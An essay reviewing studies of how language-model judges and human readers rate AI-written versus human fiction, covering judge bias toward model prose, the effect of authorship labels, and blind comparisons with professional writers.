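A judge that rewards nonsense could still be good at scoring ordinary stories. One critic's reaction to the Unslop contest hints that the problem extends to those too. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* calls the work "not especially good" and mentions that ChatGPT rated it very highly. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared people with a model judge more systematically in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of amateur stories written in response to suggested premises, and had five language models write another 100. People and a model judge then rated the stories blind, from the text alone, giving scores out of five for creativity and ten related qualities.

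| Average rating | People, human stories | People, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The judge rated the model-written stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. On six of these qualities, including creativity, it gave every model-written story full marks. Researchers call a judge's preference for its own writing self-preference, but here the preference extended to stories by five different models. Tutone and colleagues suggest that the judge rates text more highly when it resembles the patterns the judge has learned.

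On average, people also rated the model stories higher on ten of the eleven qualities, although only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge's ratings therefore mostly exaggerated a slight preference that people already had. People rated the human stories slightly higher only on surprise, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the judge rated the model stories higher on that quality too.

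The judge might still have been useful for comparing one human story with another, where favouritism towards models can't interfere. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of stories and asks whether the judge and the people put the same one first. In its simplest form,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

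Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The researchers used a version that allows for ties. The judge did best on elaboration, at 0.31, followed by 0.23 on creativity and 0.01 on surprise. If there were no ties, a score of 0.01 would mean the judge and the people ranked 50.5% of pairs in the same order, which is almost exactly chance.

That figure may make the judge look slightly worse than it is. Most of its surprise ratings were close to five, which left little room to rank the stories, and if people disagree about which stories are surprising, no judge could match their ratings closely. But the judge also did poorly on another check. Tutone and colleagues measured the stories' perplexity, which is how badly the judging model predicts each successive word. A story full of words the model predicted badly should, in some sense, be surprising to it, but the model tended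 to rate such stories slightly lower for surprise and clearly lower for originality and novelty.

This makes it harder to explain Heilig's result by saying that models reward anything strange. His sentences are strange to people, but they might be fairly predictable to a GPT model if they resemble the prose that GPT models write. Measuring their perplexity would test this.

The judge also seemed to assess creativity differently from people. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and a few similar qualities, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Training a model with this judge would reward it for adding detail, whether or not the story needed it.

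However, the judge's high scores would limit its influence in training. If every story gets a five for creativity, training on that score cannot make any of them more likely than the others. A judge's preferences can affect a model only if it scores some of the model's outputs higher than others, as Heilig's judges did with the street scene.

### Praise for vocabulary

A model judge can explain its scores, and Moëll tested whether such explanations were accurate, using R1, the DeepSeek model whose fiction nostalgebraist found so crowded. He took openings or other short passages from five well-known works and made weaker versions of each, such as one with simpler words, one with simpler sentence structures, and one with a generic voice in place of the author's. R1 scored each version out of ten, and Moëll repeated the procedure five times.

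R1's written reasoning included praise for the authors' vocabulary. Yet simplifying the vocabulary lowered R1's scores by only 0.41 points on average, and this drop varied so much that it was barely distinguishable from zero. Simplifying the structure lowered scores by 2.8 points, and making the voice generic lowered them by 2.3. The effect of voice depended heavily on the author, with the Woolf passage losing 5.7 points and the Orwell passage only 0.4. When Moëll weakened everything at once, scores fell by an average of 5.6 points. An exploratory comparison with another model, Qwen's QwQ, showed broadly the same pattern.

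Anyone who relied on R1's explanations would therefore have misunderstood what it rewarded. This may partly explain why reasoning did not stop the GPT models from rewarding Heilig's nonsense. A model's written reasons may not be what caused its score, and a fluent account of a sentence's merits is not evidence that the sentence has them.

Moëll's results may differ from Heilig's, in which exotic words appeared to earn higher scores, because Heilig's versions changed the imagery and grammar as well as the words, and his judges were different models. A passage from Woolf in simpler words also keeps her sentence structure, and perhaps the benefit of her reputation. When R1 judged a larger set of 30 texts, its reasoning included the name of the author or the work for six of them, including four of the five literary passages. Those four scored 9.5 on average, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's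 *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. It is reasonable to suspect that fame raised the scores, but there are too few texts to establish it.

To test that suspicion, Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of the literary authors. They averaged 7.8 over five runs, against 9.3 for the originals. As he acknowledges, the imitations were probably worse, so the difference may not be due to fame. The imitation of Toni Morrison averaged 9.0, close to the originals' average. It describes a barn that "held the weight of every scream pressed into its beams", an image that resembles nostalgebraist's eyeball kicks.

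Moëll concludes that R1 rewards intention over correctness. It gave competent news reports about six out of ten, because they merely avoided mistakes, and reserved nine or ten for writing that took risks. Many human critics would agree with this standard, but it is easy to exploit if the judge can't tell a deliberate oddity from a random one, since a sentence about gods bleeding through a hash looks deliberate.

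### When model judges are useful

Model judges do better when the texts differ widely. Moëll's 30 texts came from six levels, ranging from Nobel laureates and prestige journalism down to Reddit and 4chan posts. R1 assigned 24 of them to the correct level, compared with about five expected from guessing. Two of its six mistakes were defensible, as it placed Joan Didion and George Orwell in literature instead of journalism. But the levels also differed in genre, and a model can tell a news report from a 4chan post without being able to judge which is better written.

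More specific questions may also help. *SAGE* (2026) had a model score stories separately for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical ideas. On average, canonical literature scored 4.02, pulp fiction 3.85 and model-written stories 2.83. The model-written stories scored significantly lower than both kinds of human fiction on all three measures, though their gap from canonical literature was smallest for emotion. Tutone and colleagues found the opposite, so model judges don't always favour model-written stories. The results could differ because of the questions, or because the human stories in *SAGE* were published fiction instead of amateur responses to prompts.

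But the judge did not separate canonical literature from pulp with statistical confidence. More worryingly, an earlier version of the *SAGE* paper reports that over 600 evaluations, the scores were extremely consistent but almost the same whether the judge worked from a story's content or from metadata about the story. A judge could produce such scores by giving each book roughly the mark that its reputation suggests. It would then agree with the critics about *Beloved* but be of little use for a manuscript that nobody has reviewed.

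*Literary Language Mashup* (2026) recommends using models only for a first opinion on a text's editorial quality, with somebody else making the decision. Its experiments with very short fiction found that models could not replace human judges. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

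The essay *When Evaluating Literary Fiction, Next-Generation Large Language Models* argues that models judge whether a manuscript is publishable far better than literary agents do, because the models actually read it. But it warns that a model will overrate writing it believes to be the user's own, and may be too harsh if the user asks it to be critical. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) finds that authorship labels bias both people and models.

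A user can remove the author's name and ask a neutral question, but neither precaution would have helped with Heilig's sentences, which came with no name attached. Before using a model as a judge in training, a developer could at least test it on similar nonsense and reject it if it prefers the nonsense to plain prose. The test would need new sentences each time, because a model may learn to recognise the old ones.

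## What readers are told about the author: the label experiments

Most stories come with an author's name. Researchers can measure how the name affects readers' judgements by giving people the same text under different authorship labels. If they use both human and model-written stories and label some of them falsely, they can also measure the effect of the text itself.

### Six stories, two labels

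Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effect of author labels in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. According to Crónica's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas con IA* (2026), they paired three stories by human authors, published in well-regarded magazines or collections, with three by ChatGPT. In the main experiment, 1,682 adults were given a story labelled as written by either a person or ChatGPT, and the label was false half the time. They then rated the story's quality and how absorbed they had been.

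Each participant read one story, although Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) and the Ukrainian site Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026) report that each read all six. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 participants, describes them as reading "either a human-written or AI-generated story", and Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* describes the published experiment in the same way. Someone who reads six stories can compare them and may work out what the researchers are after. The findings here are instead differences between the averages of separate groups, with about 280 readers for each story, roughly 140 for each label.

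According to Il Foglio, ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for absorption, and the human label raised scores by about another 3%, whoever had written the story. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories under a false human label. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) and many other reports led with this result. The text mattered more than the label, though leading with this result can make it sound as if the false label made the stories popular. Suppose a human story with an AI label scores 100 for quality, and the two effects simply add. The same story with a human label would score about 103, while a ChatGPT story would score 106 with an AI label and about 109 with a human one.

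| | Readers told that ChatGPT wrote it | Readers told that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

These figures are rough reconstructions from the reported percentages. They imply that ChatGPT's stories would still have come out ahead with honest labels, by 106 to 103. The headline of *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, adds that ChatGPT won only as long as readers didn't know the author, which these figures contradict.

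The text effect rests on only three pairs of stories, and it may not have existed a couple of years earlier. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a similar study that Haoran Chu co-wrote. Readers in that study rated stories lower when they believed an AI had written them, whether or not it had, so the label worked in the same direction in both studies. However, they found the human-written stories slightly more engaging. ChatGPT may have improved since then, or the two teams may just have chosen different stories.

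### Wrong more often than chance

In two follow-up experiments, another 905 people read one human story and one ChatGPT story without labels and guessed which was which. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* reports 39.93% correct among 424 people and 51.97% among 481. The second result is about what chance would produce, but the first is clearly worse, since with that many people chance alone would rarely move the result more than five points from 50%.

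Readers who can't tell the stories apart get about half right. These readers got only 40% right, so they must have noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Watson's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* reports Weisberg's suggestion, from the paper's discussion, that readers liked ChatGPT's story better and, because they had a low opinion of AI, concluded that a human must have written it. If so, a guess about authorship is partly a judgement of quality. But the same reasoning should have pushed the second group below half as well, and it didn't.

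People who said they knew AI systems well did better at the task, but those who said they knew literature well did not. Інше ТВ mentions dashes and certain sentence constructions as the signs of ChatGPT's writing, and people can learn to spot those without having a view on whether the story is good.

### The man on the bus

Everyone in Sears and Weisberg's main experiment saw a label, so the results show the gap between the two labels but not whether "human" raises readers' opinion of a story or "ChatGPT" lowers it. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University included a group without labels in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*.

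Haverals and Martin chose thirty exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine ways. A man argues with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. For each exercise, they gave GPT-4 a plain version of the anecdote and a brief instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and kept whatever it produced. The 556 participants each read five pairs of passages and picked the one in each pair that better matched the style in question. One group saw the passages labelled only A and B, with no mention of AI. Another group saw correct authorship labels, and a third saw the same labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

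| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Among people, the correct labels lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points and the false ones raised it by 6.2, so the penalty and the bonus were about the same size. Haverals and Martin define the bias as the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. That difference combines two changes, because swapping the labels moves the human label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's.

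The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns choices into scores for reward models, can separate the text from the label. Let t be the advantage of GPT-4's text over Queneau's, and let l be the advantage of having the human label when the other passage has the AI label. The gap d in the formula is then t − l with correct labels and t + l with swapped ones. People's choices give

t − l = ln(47.8/52.2) = −0.09

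t + l = ln(61.5/38.5) = 0.47

so t is 0.19 and l is 0.28. The label counted for about one and a half times as much as the difference between the texts. As a check, the formula predicts that people who see no labels will choose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time, very close to the real 55.3%. For the models, t is −0.14 and l is 0.72, so the label outweighed the text by about five to one. (The check works less well there, predicting 46.5% instead of 49.4%.)

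The human participants judged only how well a passage fitted a style, not its overall quality. Some of the 13.7 points may also be respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau and his translator while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin saw this problem and tried the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even paired "an award-winning AI" with an unnamed human. The bias stayed about as large, but they tested these labels only on models.

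All thirteen models were more biased than the people. In a second study, fourteen models judged passages written by the same fourteen models, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points. Tutone and colleagues found that their model judge strongly favoured model-written stories, but it judged them without author labels. The findings are compatible because a model can prefer the way models write and still mark a passage down when a label attributes it to a model.

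### Nine forbidden letters

One of Queneau's exercises can be checked objectively because it is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's version has no "e" and uses phrases like "Saint-Thingy" for the name of a station. GPT-4's version contains the letter nine times.

The models chose the faulty lipogram 29% of the time under correct labels and 64% of the time when swapped labels attributed it to a human. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under swapped labels, 18% of the time compared with 39% under correct ones. Each group had only about thirty people, so that drop may be chance, but they showed no sign of excusing the mistakes when the text was attributed to a human.

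When an exercise's rule is a matter of taste, the models' reasons changed along with their choices. Wright wrote the Cockney exercise in heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4 mostly used ordinary spelling with words like "geezer". Under correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time. With the labels swapped, they chose it 90% of the time, while people's choices moved by only 12 percentage points. One model dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" under correct labels, but found it "more natural and less forced" when the labels were swapped. Another then called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

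Haverals and Martin take these reversals as evidence that the label changes the standard a judge applies. That may be right, but Moëll's experiment with R1 suggests that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what produced its score, so the models may have reacted to the label and generated reasons afterwards. Nobody asked the human participants for reasons. They took longer without labels, about 116 seconds compared with 90, as one would expect if a label lets people read less closely.

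Models weren't more suggestible than people on every exercise. For "Feminine", which Wright renders as a gushing monologue about hats and dressmakers, swapping the labels shifted people's judgements by 21 points and models' by 8.

### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

Neither experiment provides much evidence on whether readers could be persuaded not to mark down writing for being by AI. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans tried hard to persuade them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes sixteen experiments they ran with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT had written all the samples, and learning this lowered people's evaluations by an average of 6.2%, enough to take a story from 7 out of 10 to about 6.6.

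Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty for writing attributed to AI. They changed the story's perspective, made the AI seem more human and presented the work as a collaboration between a person and a machine. They also compared poetry with prose, varied the tone and used characters who weren't human. In a later phase, they asked 3,590 people to judge the writing as art or on its objective qualities.

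This is the best evidence that the penalty is real and hard to shift, because it doesn't depend on one story or one wording. The research included no human-written stories, so it can't be used to compare them with ChatGPT's. It also measured attitudes some time ago, and according to the University of Michigan, the penalty could shrink or even reverse as such writing becomes common. In Sears and Weisberg's study the penalty was only about 3%, but they used different stories and rating scales, so this is weak evidence that it has begun to shrink.

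Readers may rate a story lower when it is labelled as AI-written, yet be just as willing to finish it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a story by GPT-4 with either a human or an AI label. They asked people to rate the story, then asked how much money they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. The AI label lowered the ratings, but most people were willing to put the same time and money into the story under either label, as Johnson (2025) reports in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*. The lower ratings may partly reflect what people feel they ought to say. Or paying for an ending may measure curiosity about the plot, which a reader can have about a story they think is bad.

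### Why the human label helps

Berg and colleagues' explanation is that people see a machine's creative work as inauthentic, and so as less worthy of appreciation. Weisberg, in Watson, thinks instead that people underestimate what AI can do because they assume creative writing takes life experience or emotional understanding. On her account, readers expect the story to be worse and then find it worse. If Berg and colleagues are right, readers could value the story less even while agreeing that every sentence is as good as a human's.

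Describing the AI as award-winning didn't improve its ratings, which suggests that low expectations aren't the whole explanation for the penalty. But the judges in that test were models, so the result may not hold for people. Berg and colleagues tried something close to asking people to judge objective qualities, such as whether a sentence is clear or vivid, which don't depend on who wrote it. This didn't reliably reduce the penalty, as it should have if authenticity were the only cause. Either the penalty is broader than authenticity or people can't set authenticity aside when asked to.

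Science fiction may be an exception. In the second of Messingschlager and Appel's two experiments, the AI label did not reduce readers' absorption in science fiction. In Haverals and Martin's science fiction exercise, people chose GPT-4's version slightly more often under the correct labels (61%) than under the swapped ones (55%), although the groups were again tiny. Both explanations can account for this. Human authors have not met aliens either, so a machine's lack of experience is less of a handicap in science fiction, and a story by a machine may even seem more authentic.

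Dislike of AI could also be responsible, but the evidence conflicts. According to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, Sears and Weisberg found that people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's. Messingschlager and Appel found no effect of people's attitudes in either of their experiments.

### Why the text helps

Weisberg thinks readers preferred ChatGPT's stories to begin with because AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process, while human stories are often subtler and more complex. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who took no part in the research, told reporters that models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost anyone. That is roughly what approval training should produce, since it rewards whatever most raters like.

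Watson adds Weisberg's more specific observation that ChatGPT's versions mostly stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. A stated theme makes a story easier to follow, so this could be just one example of easier reading. But it is also a cue in the text, because readers who can immediately say what a story was about may credit it with depth when its theme was only stated, not developed.

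The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because ChatGPT's stories had both plain prose and stated themes, and also differed from the human stories in many other ways. Researchers could separate them by cutting only the sentences that state the theme, then checking whether quality ratings fell while people followed and enjoyed the story just as much.

ChatGPT's lead was at least as large for absorption as for quality, which counts against the more suspicious reading that its stories merely sounded deep. If that were so, one might expect readers to rate the stories highly without being drawn in, but these readers said they were drawn in. Some people will reply that easy fiction is always absorbing and that this is what's wrong with it, but that is a disagreement about what makes fiction good, and these readers were entitled to their own view.

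### No neutral label

Readers rate the same model-written story lower when they are told that an AI wrote it. A company that wants to show off its model can therefore omit the label, and a critic who wants to dismiss the result can include it. Each can correctly say that the other's choice influenced the readers.

Leaving out all labels only partly solves this. Readers who are told nothing about an author will often assume a person, so a blind rating of a single story is effectively a rating with the human label. And if Weisberg is right about the guesses, readers who wonder about the author will decide that the story they liked was the human one. A blind test can still compare two stories, because readers make the same assumption about both, and its effect mostly cancels out of the ranking even though it stays in the scores. For the same reason, the penalty should have little effect on approval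 training in which raters choose between two answers from one model, since both answers come from a machine.

Which rating to trust depends on whether authorship is among a story's merits. Il Foglio argues that it isn't, and calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life behind it an aesthetic prejudice, almost impossible to recognise in oneself. The same article quotes the writer Luke Kennard, who teaches at the University of Birmingham and considers AI an existential threat, built on stolen texts and housed in destructive data centres. His objections could be good reasons to refuse to read a model's story, but they aren't reasons to think its sentences are worse or to mark them down.

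A reader who values fiction as something one person tells another learns a relevant fact from a true AI label, and a false human label would cheat them. Whether an influence counts as manipulation, in the sense used here, depends on whether the evaluator noticed it and would accept it. Researchers could therefore show people how much the label changed their ratings and let them revise. Readers who still gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI-written would be defending a view about what stories are for, while those who raised their ratings would be admitting that the label had swayed their judgement in a way they didn't accept.

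## Blind comparisons with professional writers

A blind test hides who wrote each story, so evaluators can't mark one down because a model wrote it. They still see every cue in the text that could sway them, including the narrator's compliments, the sentence that states the theme, and prose that sounds literary. A model can therefore win fairly, but the result may not show why evaluators preferred its writing. These tests are most informative when the human competitors write well and the evaluators can tell good writing from a convincing imitation.

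### Fifty authors to imitate

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writing by 28 trained writers with writing by three language models. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing, and several have since won fellowships or signed with major publishers.

The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same instructions, which contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which they were to write their own version. The writers earned $75 per piece and had no time limit.

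In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked only from these instructions. For the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to turn the summaries back into that author's prose. They left the passages used in the test out of the training data.

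The 28 writers also served as expert readers, alongside 516 college-educated general readers, but never judged their own work. In some trials, readers saw a human excerpt and a model's excerpt of the same scene, in random order, and chose the better written one. In others, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

The results are odds ratios. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, the odds of their choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of their choosing the human one are (1 − p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

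OR = (p / (1 − p))².

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything above 1 favours the model. Because the ratio is squared, it exaggerates the margin in votes. At a ratio of 1.87, the model won 58% of the time, although the figure could be misread as almost two votes to one.

| Odds ratio (share choosing the model) | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
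| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The shares for the fine-tuned model come from Chakrabarty and colleagues, and the others follow from the formula.

The experts clearly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to human writing. This second preference was strong for style but modest for quality (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%). General readers already liked the prompted models' writing and liked the fine-tuned model's even more. However, they barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 in the first round and 0.12 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.41 and 0.67, so their judgements are less likely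 to reflect passing taste.

### What fine-tuning changed

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports two rounds of comparisons between human and model excerpts, judged by experts and by 131 general readers, with each pair decided by majority vote. On quality, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of first-round pairs, but the model's in 62% of second-round pairs, which used a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The first round pooled three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors, so some of the reversal could have come from the change of contestants. However, GPT-4o won only 12% of its own first-round pairs with the experts, so fine-tuning improved its result about fivefold. General readers' verdicts on GPT-4o did not change significantly between rounds.

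Fine-tuning evidently removed something that bothered the experts much more than the general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for it with Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt, the less often experts chose it, but general readers were no less likely to choose it. The density of clichés explained about 16% of this link among the experts, and three stylistic features together explained about a quarter, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

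This is strong evidence that a model can earn praise by writing well. The fine-tuning used only published prose, with no ratings, and the experts' opinion of the writing rose as the model's habitual style disappeared. If earlier training for approval had taught GPT-4o tricks for impressing readers, they did not work on these experts.

But a famous style may influence judges even without a byline. A judge who recognises Marilynne Robinson's style in an excerpt may rate it more highly because of her reputation, much as R1 may have done with the famous passages in Moëll's experiment. The human writers were also imitating Robinson, but readers found the fine-tuned model's imitations closer to her style, so the model would have gained more from any such effect.

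The task also favored the model, which had been trained to do exactly this, expanding a summary into an author's prose, on an average of 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. The writers were paid to imitate someone else's voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be very good mimics. The result could have been different if the comparison had used the writers' own best stories, and 450 words are too few to test a plot.

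### The experts' reasons and second thoughts

Both groups of readers had to justify their choices with evidence from the text. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more, quoted more and discussed how the narrator's point of view shaped the passage. They sometimes independently picked out the same detail, such as an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

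In one of the Robinson pairs, the narrator longs for a woman named Sylvie, who has gone off into the woods. The human writer observes that bark only feels warm when the sun has been on it. In the fine-tuned model's version, Sylvie's absence is "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". An expert who preferred the model's version cited the rhythm of the short parallel clauses before that phrase, which begin "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". This is a good reason, and anyone can check it against the text. But absence as a kind of presence is a familiar paradox, and a sceptic might say that the rhythm makes it sound deeper than it is.

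A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers gave hour-long interviews. Each had received fifteen pairs of excerpts to review. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to another writer's. One interviewee had thought they could recognise AI writing and was "pretty horrified". Another began to doubt their grasp of language. A third conceded that, at least line by line, the model wrote competently, was sometimes funny and understood irony.

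If cues in the text had swayed the experts in a way they would not accept, they might have disowned their choices when they learned which texts were by AI. One came close, saying they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more distinctive. Others kept their opinion of the sentences but now said the value of writing lay in the process or the human experience behind it. The interviews can't show whether their first or later judgements were sounder, because the writers now knew the labels, which lower people's opinion of AI writing, and had looked only at pairs that the AI had won.

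Another study gives some support to the worry about readability. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) had 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds rank four endings to each of 25 Japanese stories without knowing where the endings came from. Endings drafted by ChatGPT and edited by the story's author ranked highest on average for quality but lowest for originality. The differences were small, and the edited endings' lead over the author's own was not statistically significant. Even so, trained readers can evidently find a text both well made and unoriginal, and asking them only which excerpt is better written would miss their judgement of its originality.

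### Tests on the open internet

Two better-known tests used self-selected readers. In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence published eight stories of about 350 words on the theme of a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote four, and novelists including Lawrence and Robin Hobb wrote the others. In *So ... is AI writing any good?*, Lawrence (2025) asked visitors to guess whether AI had written each story and to rate it out of five. He reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* that, as a group, they guessed three stories right and three wrong, and were split on the other two. ChatGPT's stories had the higher average rating, and one of them was rated highest of the eight.

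Lawrence stressed that the test was not scientific and that these novelists don't usually write stories this short (flash fiction). The first story drew about 3,000 votes on who wrote it, but the last drew only 1,129 ratings. A commenter on another blog suggested that readers who found the stories mediocre gave up and didn't vote, which would mean that those who did vote were easier to please. Lawrence had also asked voters to consider both the quality of the writing and their belief that a human wrote it, so the guesses and the ratings may have influenced each other. Most voters thought that Janny Wurts's story was AI-written, and this belief may have lowered its ratings, as an AI label usually does, even though the story carried no label.

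A New York Times quiz in March 2026 drew far more people. Claude Opus 4.5 chose five published passages and wrote its own version of each, and readers picked which of the two they preferred. The shares below come from *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post by a reader who found them baffling.

| Source of the human passage | Chose the human passage | Chose Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian*, Cormac McCarthy | 50% | 50% |
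| *A Wizard of Earthsea*, Ursula K. Le Guin | 51% | 49% |
| *The Demon-Haunted World*, Carl Sagan | 35% | 65% |
| *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel | 56% | 44% |
| "The Fish", Elizabeth Bishop | 52% | 48% |

Claude's average here is 51%, or 48% without the Sagan passage, which is popular science. Earlier tallies were higher. The blog post *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded Claude ahead in four of the five pairs on 10 March, with an average of about 58%, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an overall figure of 54% among more than 86,000 readers. Later voters may have had different tastes or heard the answers. There is no way to know because the voters were self-selected, and having a large number of them doesn't solve that problem.

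The choice of passages was another weakness. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blogger's response to the quiz, objects that Claude chose the human passages its own writing was compared with, that not all of them were especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise the one about Bishop's fish. Readers who recognise it are not judging that comparison blind.

Readers who recognise none of the passages can still guess which one a person wrote. The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people decide which passage sounds human and then prefer it, because they want to prefer human writing. Weisberg proposed the opposite order for ChatGPT's stories, that readers first like a story and then credit it to a person. Read also points out that the quiz resembles approval training, so chatbots have been trained to do well at it.

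In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), non-experts read poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Only 46.6% of their 16,340 guesses about authorship were right. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and those who knew nothing about the authors preferred ChatGPT's, according to Nature Asia. Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human-written poems for a machine's incoherence.

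These data don't show whether readers guess who wrote a poem before or after they form a preference. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reanalyses the data, explains that readers rated each poem before being asked who wrote it. But the consent page had already said that the study was about authorship, so they could have been guessing as they rated. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the poems harshly in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right, a model could already win over ordinary readers with bad poems by 2024, which makes the experts' change of mind in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment more significant than ordinary readers' preferences.

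### Mr. Penrose and the missing twist

In *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*, Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things, describes how a story's shape could win over readers in a blind test. Brennan argues that the seventh story in Lawrence's test, by ChatGPT, has the traditional shape of flash fiction, which builds to a reveal at the end, but has no reveal. A careless reader would recognise the shape and mentally supply the missing reveal.

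In the story, a demon the size of a teapot appears on Mr. Penrose's desk and politely asks for tea and a biscuit. It says its superior demands a copy of *Pride and Prejudice* bound in green leather. Mr. Penrose owns one and hands it over, and the demon vanishes. He wonders whether he imagined it all or has just had "the most civilized encounter with Hell he would ever endure".

A reveal would change the meaning of what came before. The book might turn out to hide a contract, or accepting the tea might have sealed one. Nothing comes of the oddly specific request, which looks like a clue, or of the demon's mention of "unpleasant consequences", which looks like rising danger, and readers never learn why anyone in Hell wants Jane Austen. Mr. Penrose produces the book "by the grace of improbability", as if he had overcome an obstacle, although he has just said that it is on the shelf by the window.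 (One of Lawrence's commenters noticed this.) The last sentence sounds like an ending because it looks back over the encounter and offers two explanations, but neither changes the meaning of any earlier line.

Two of the human entries also build to a twist, and each twist can be stated in a sentence, whereas stating one for Mr. Penrose would require making something up. In Wurts's story, islanders believe that a curse stops demons from walking across water. They build a bridge, cross to the mainland and turn into demons, so the curse had been keeping them in. In Hobb's, a father scolds his daughter about a mess she and her friends made at a sleepover, and the mess turns out to involve a demon in the basement.

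Brennan found Hobb's twist flat, because anyone who had just read seven stories about demons would expect an eighth. The test's design may therefore have spoiled a real twist, and a twist that wasn't in the text may still have worked on readers.

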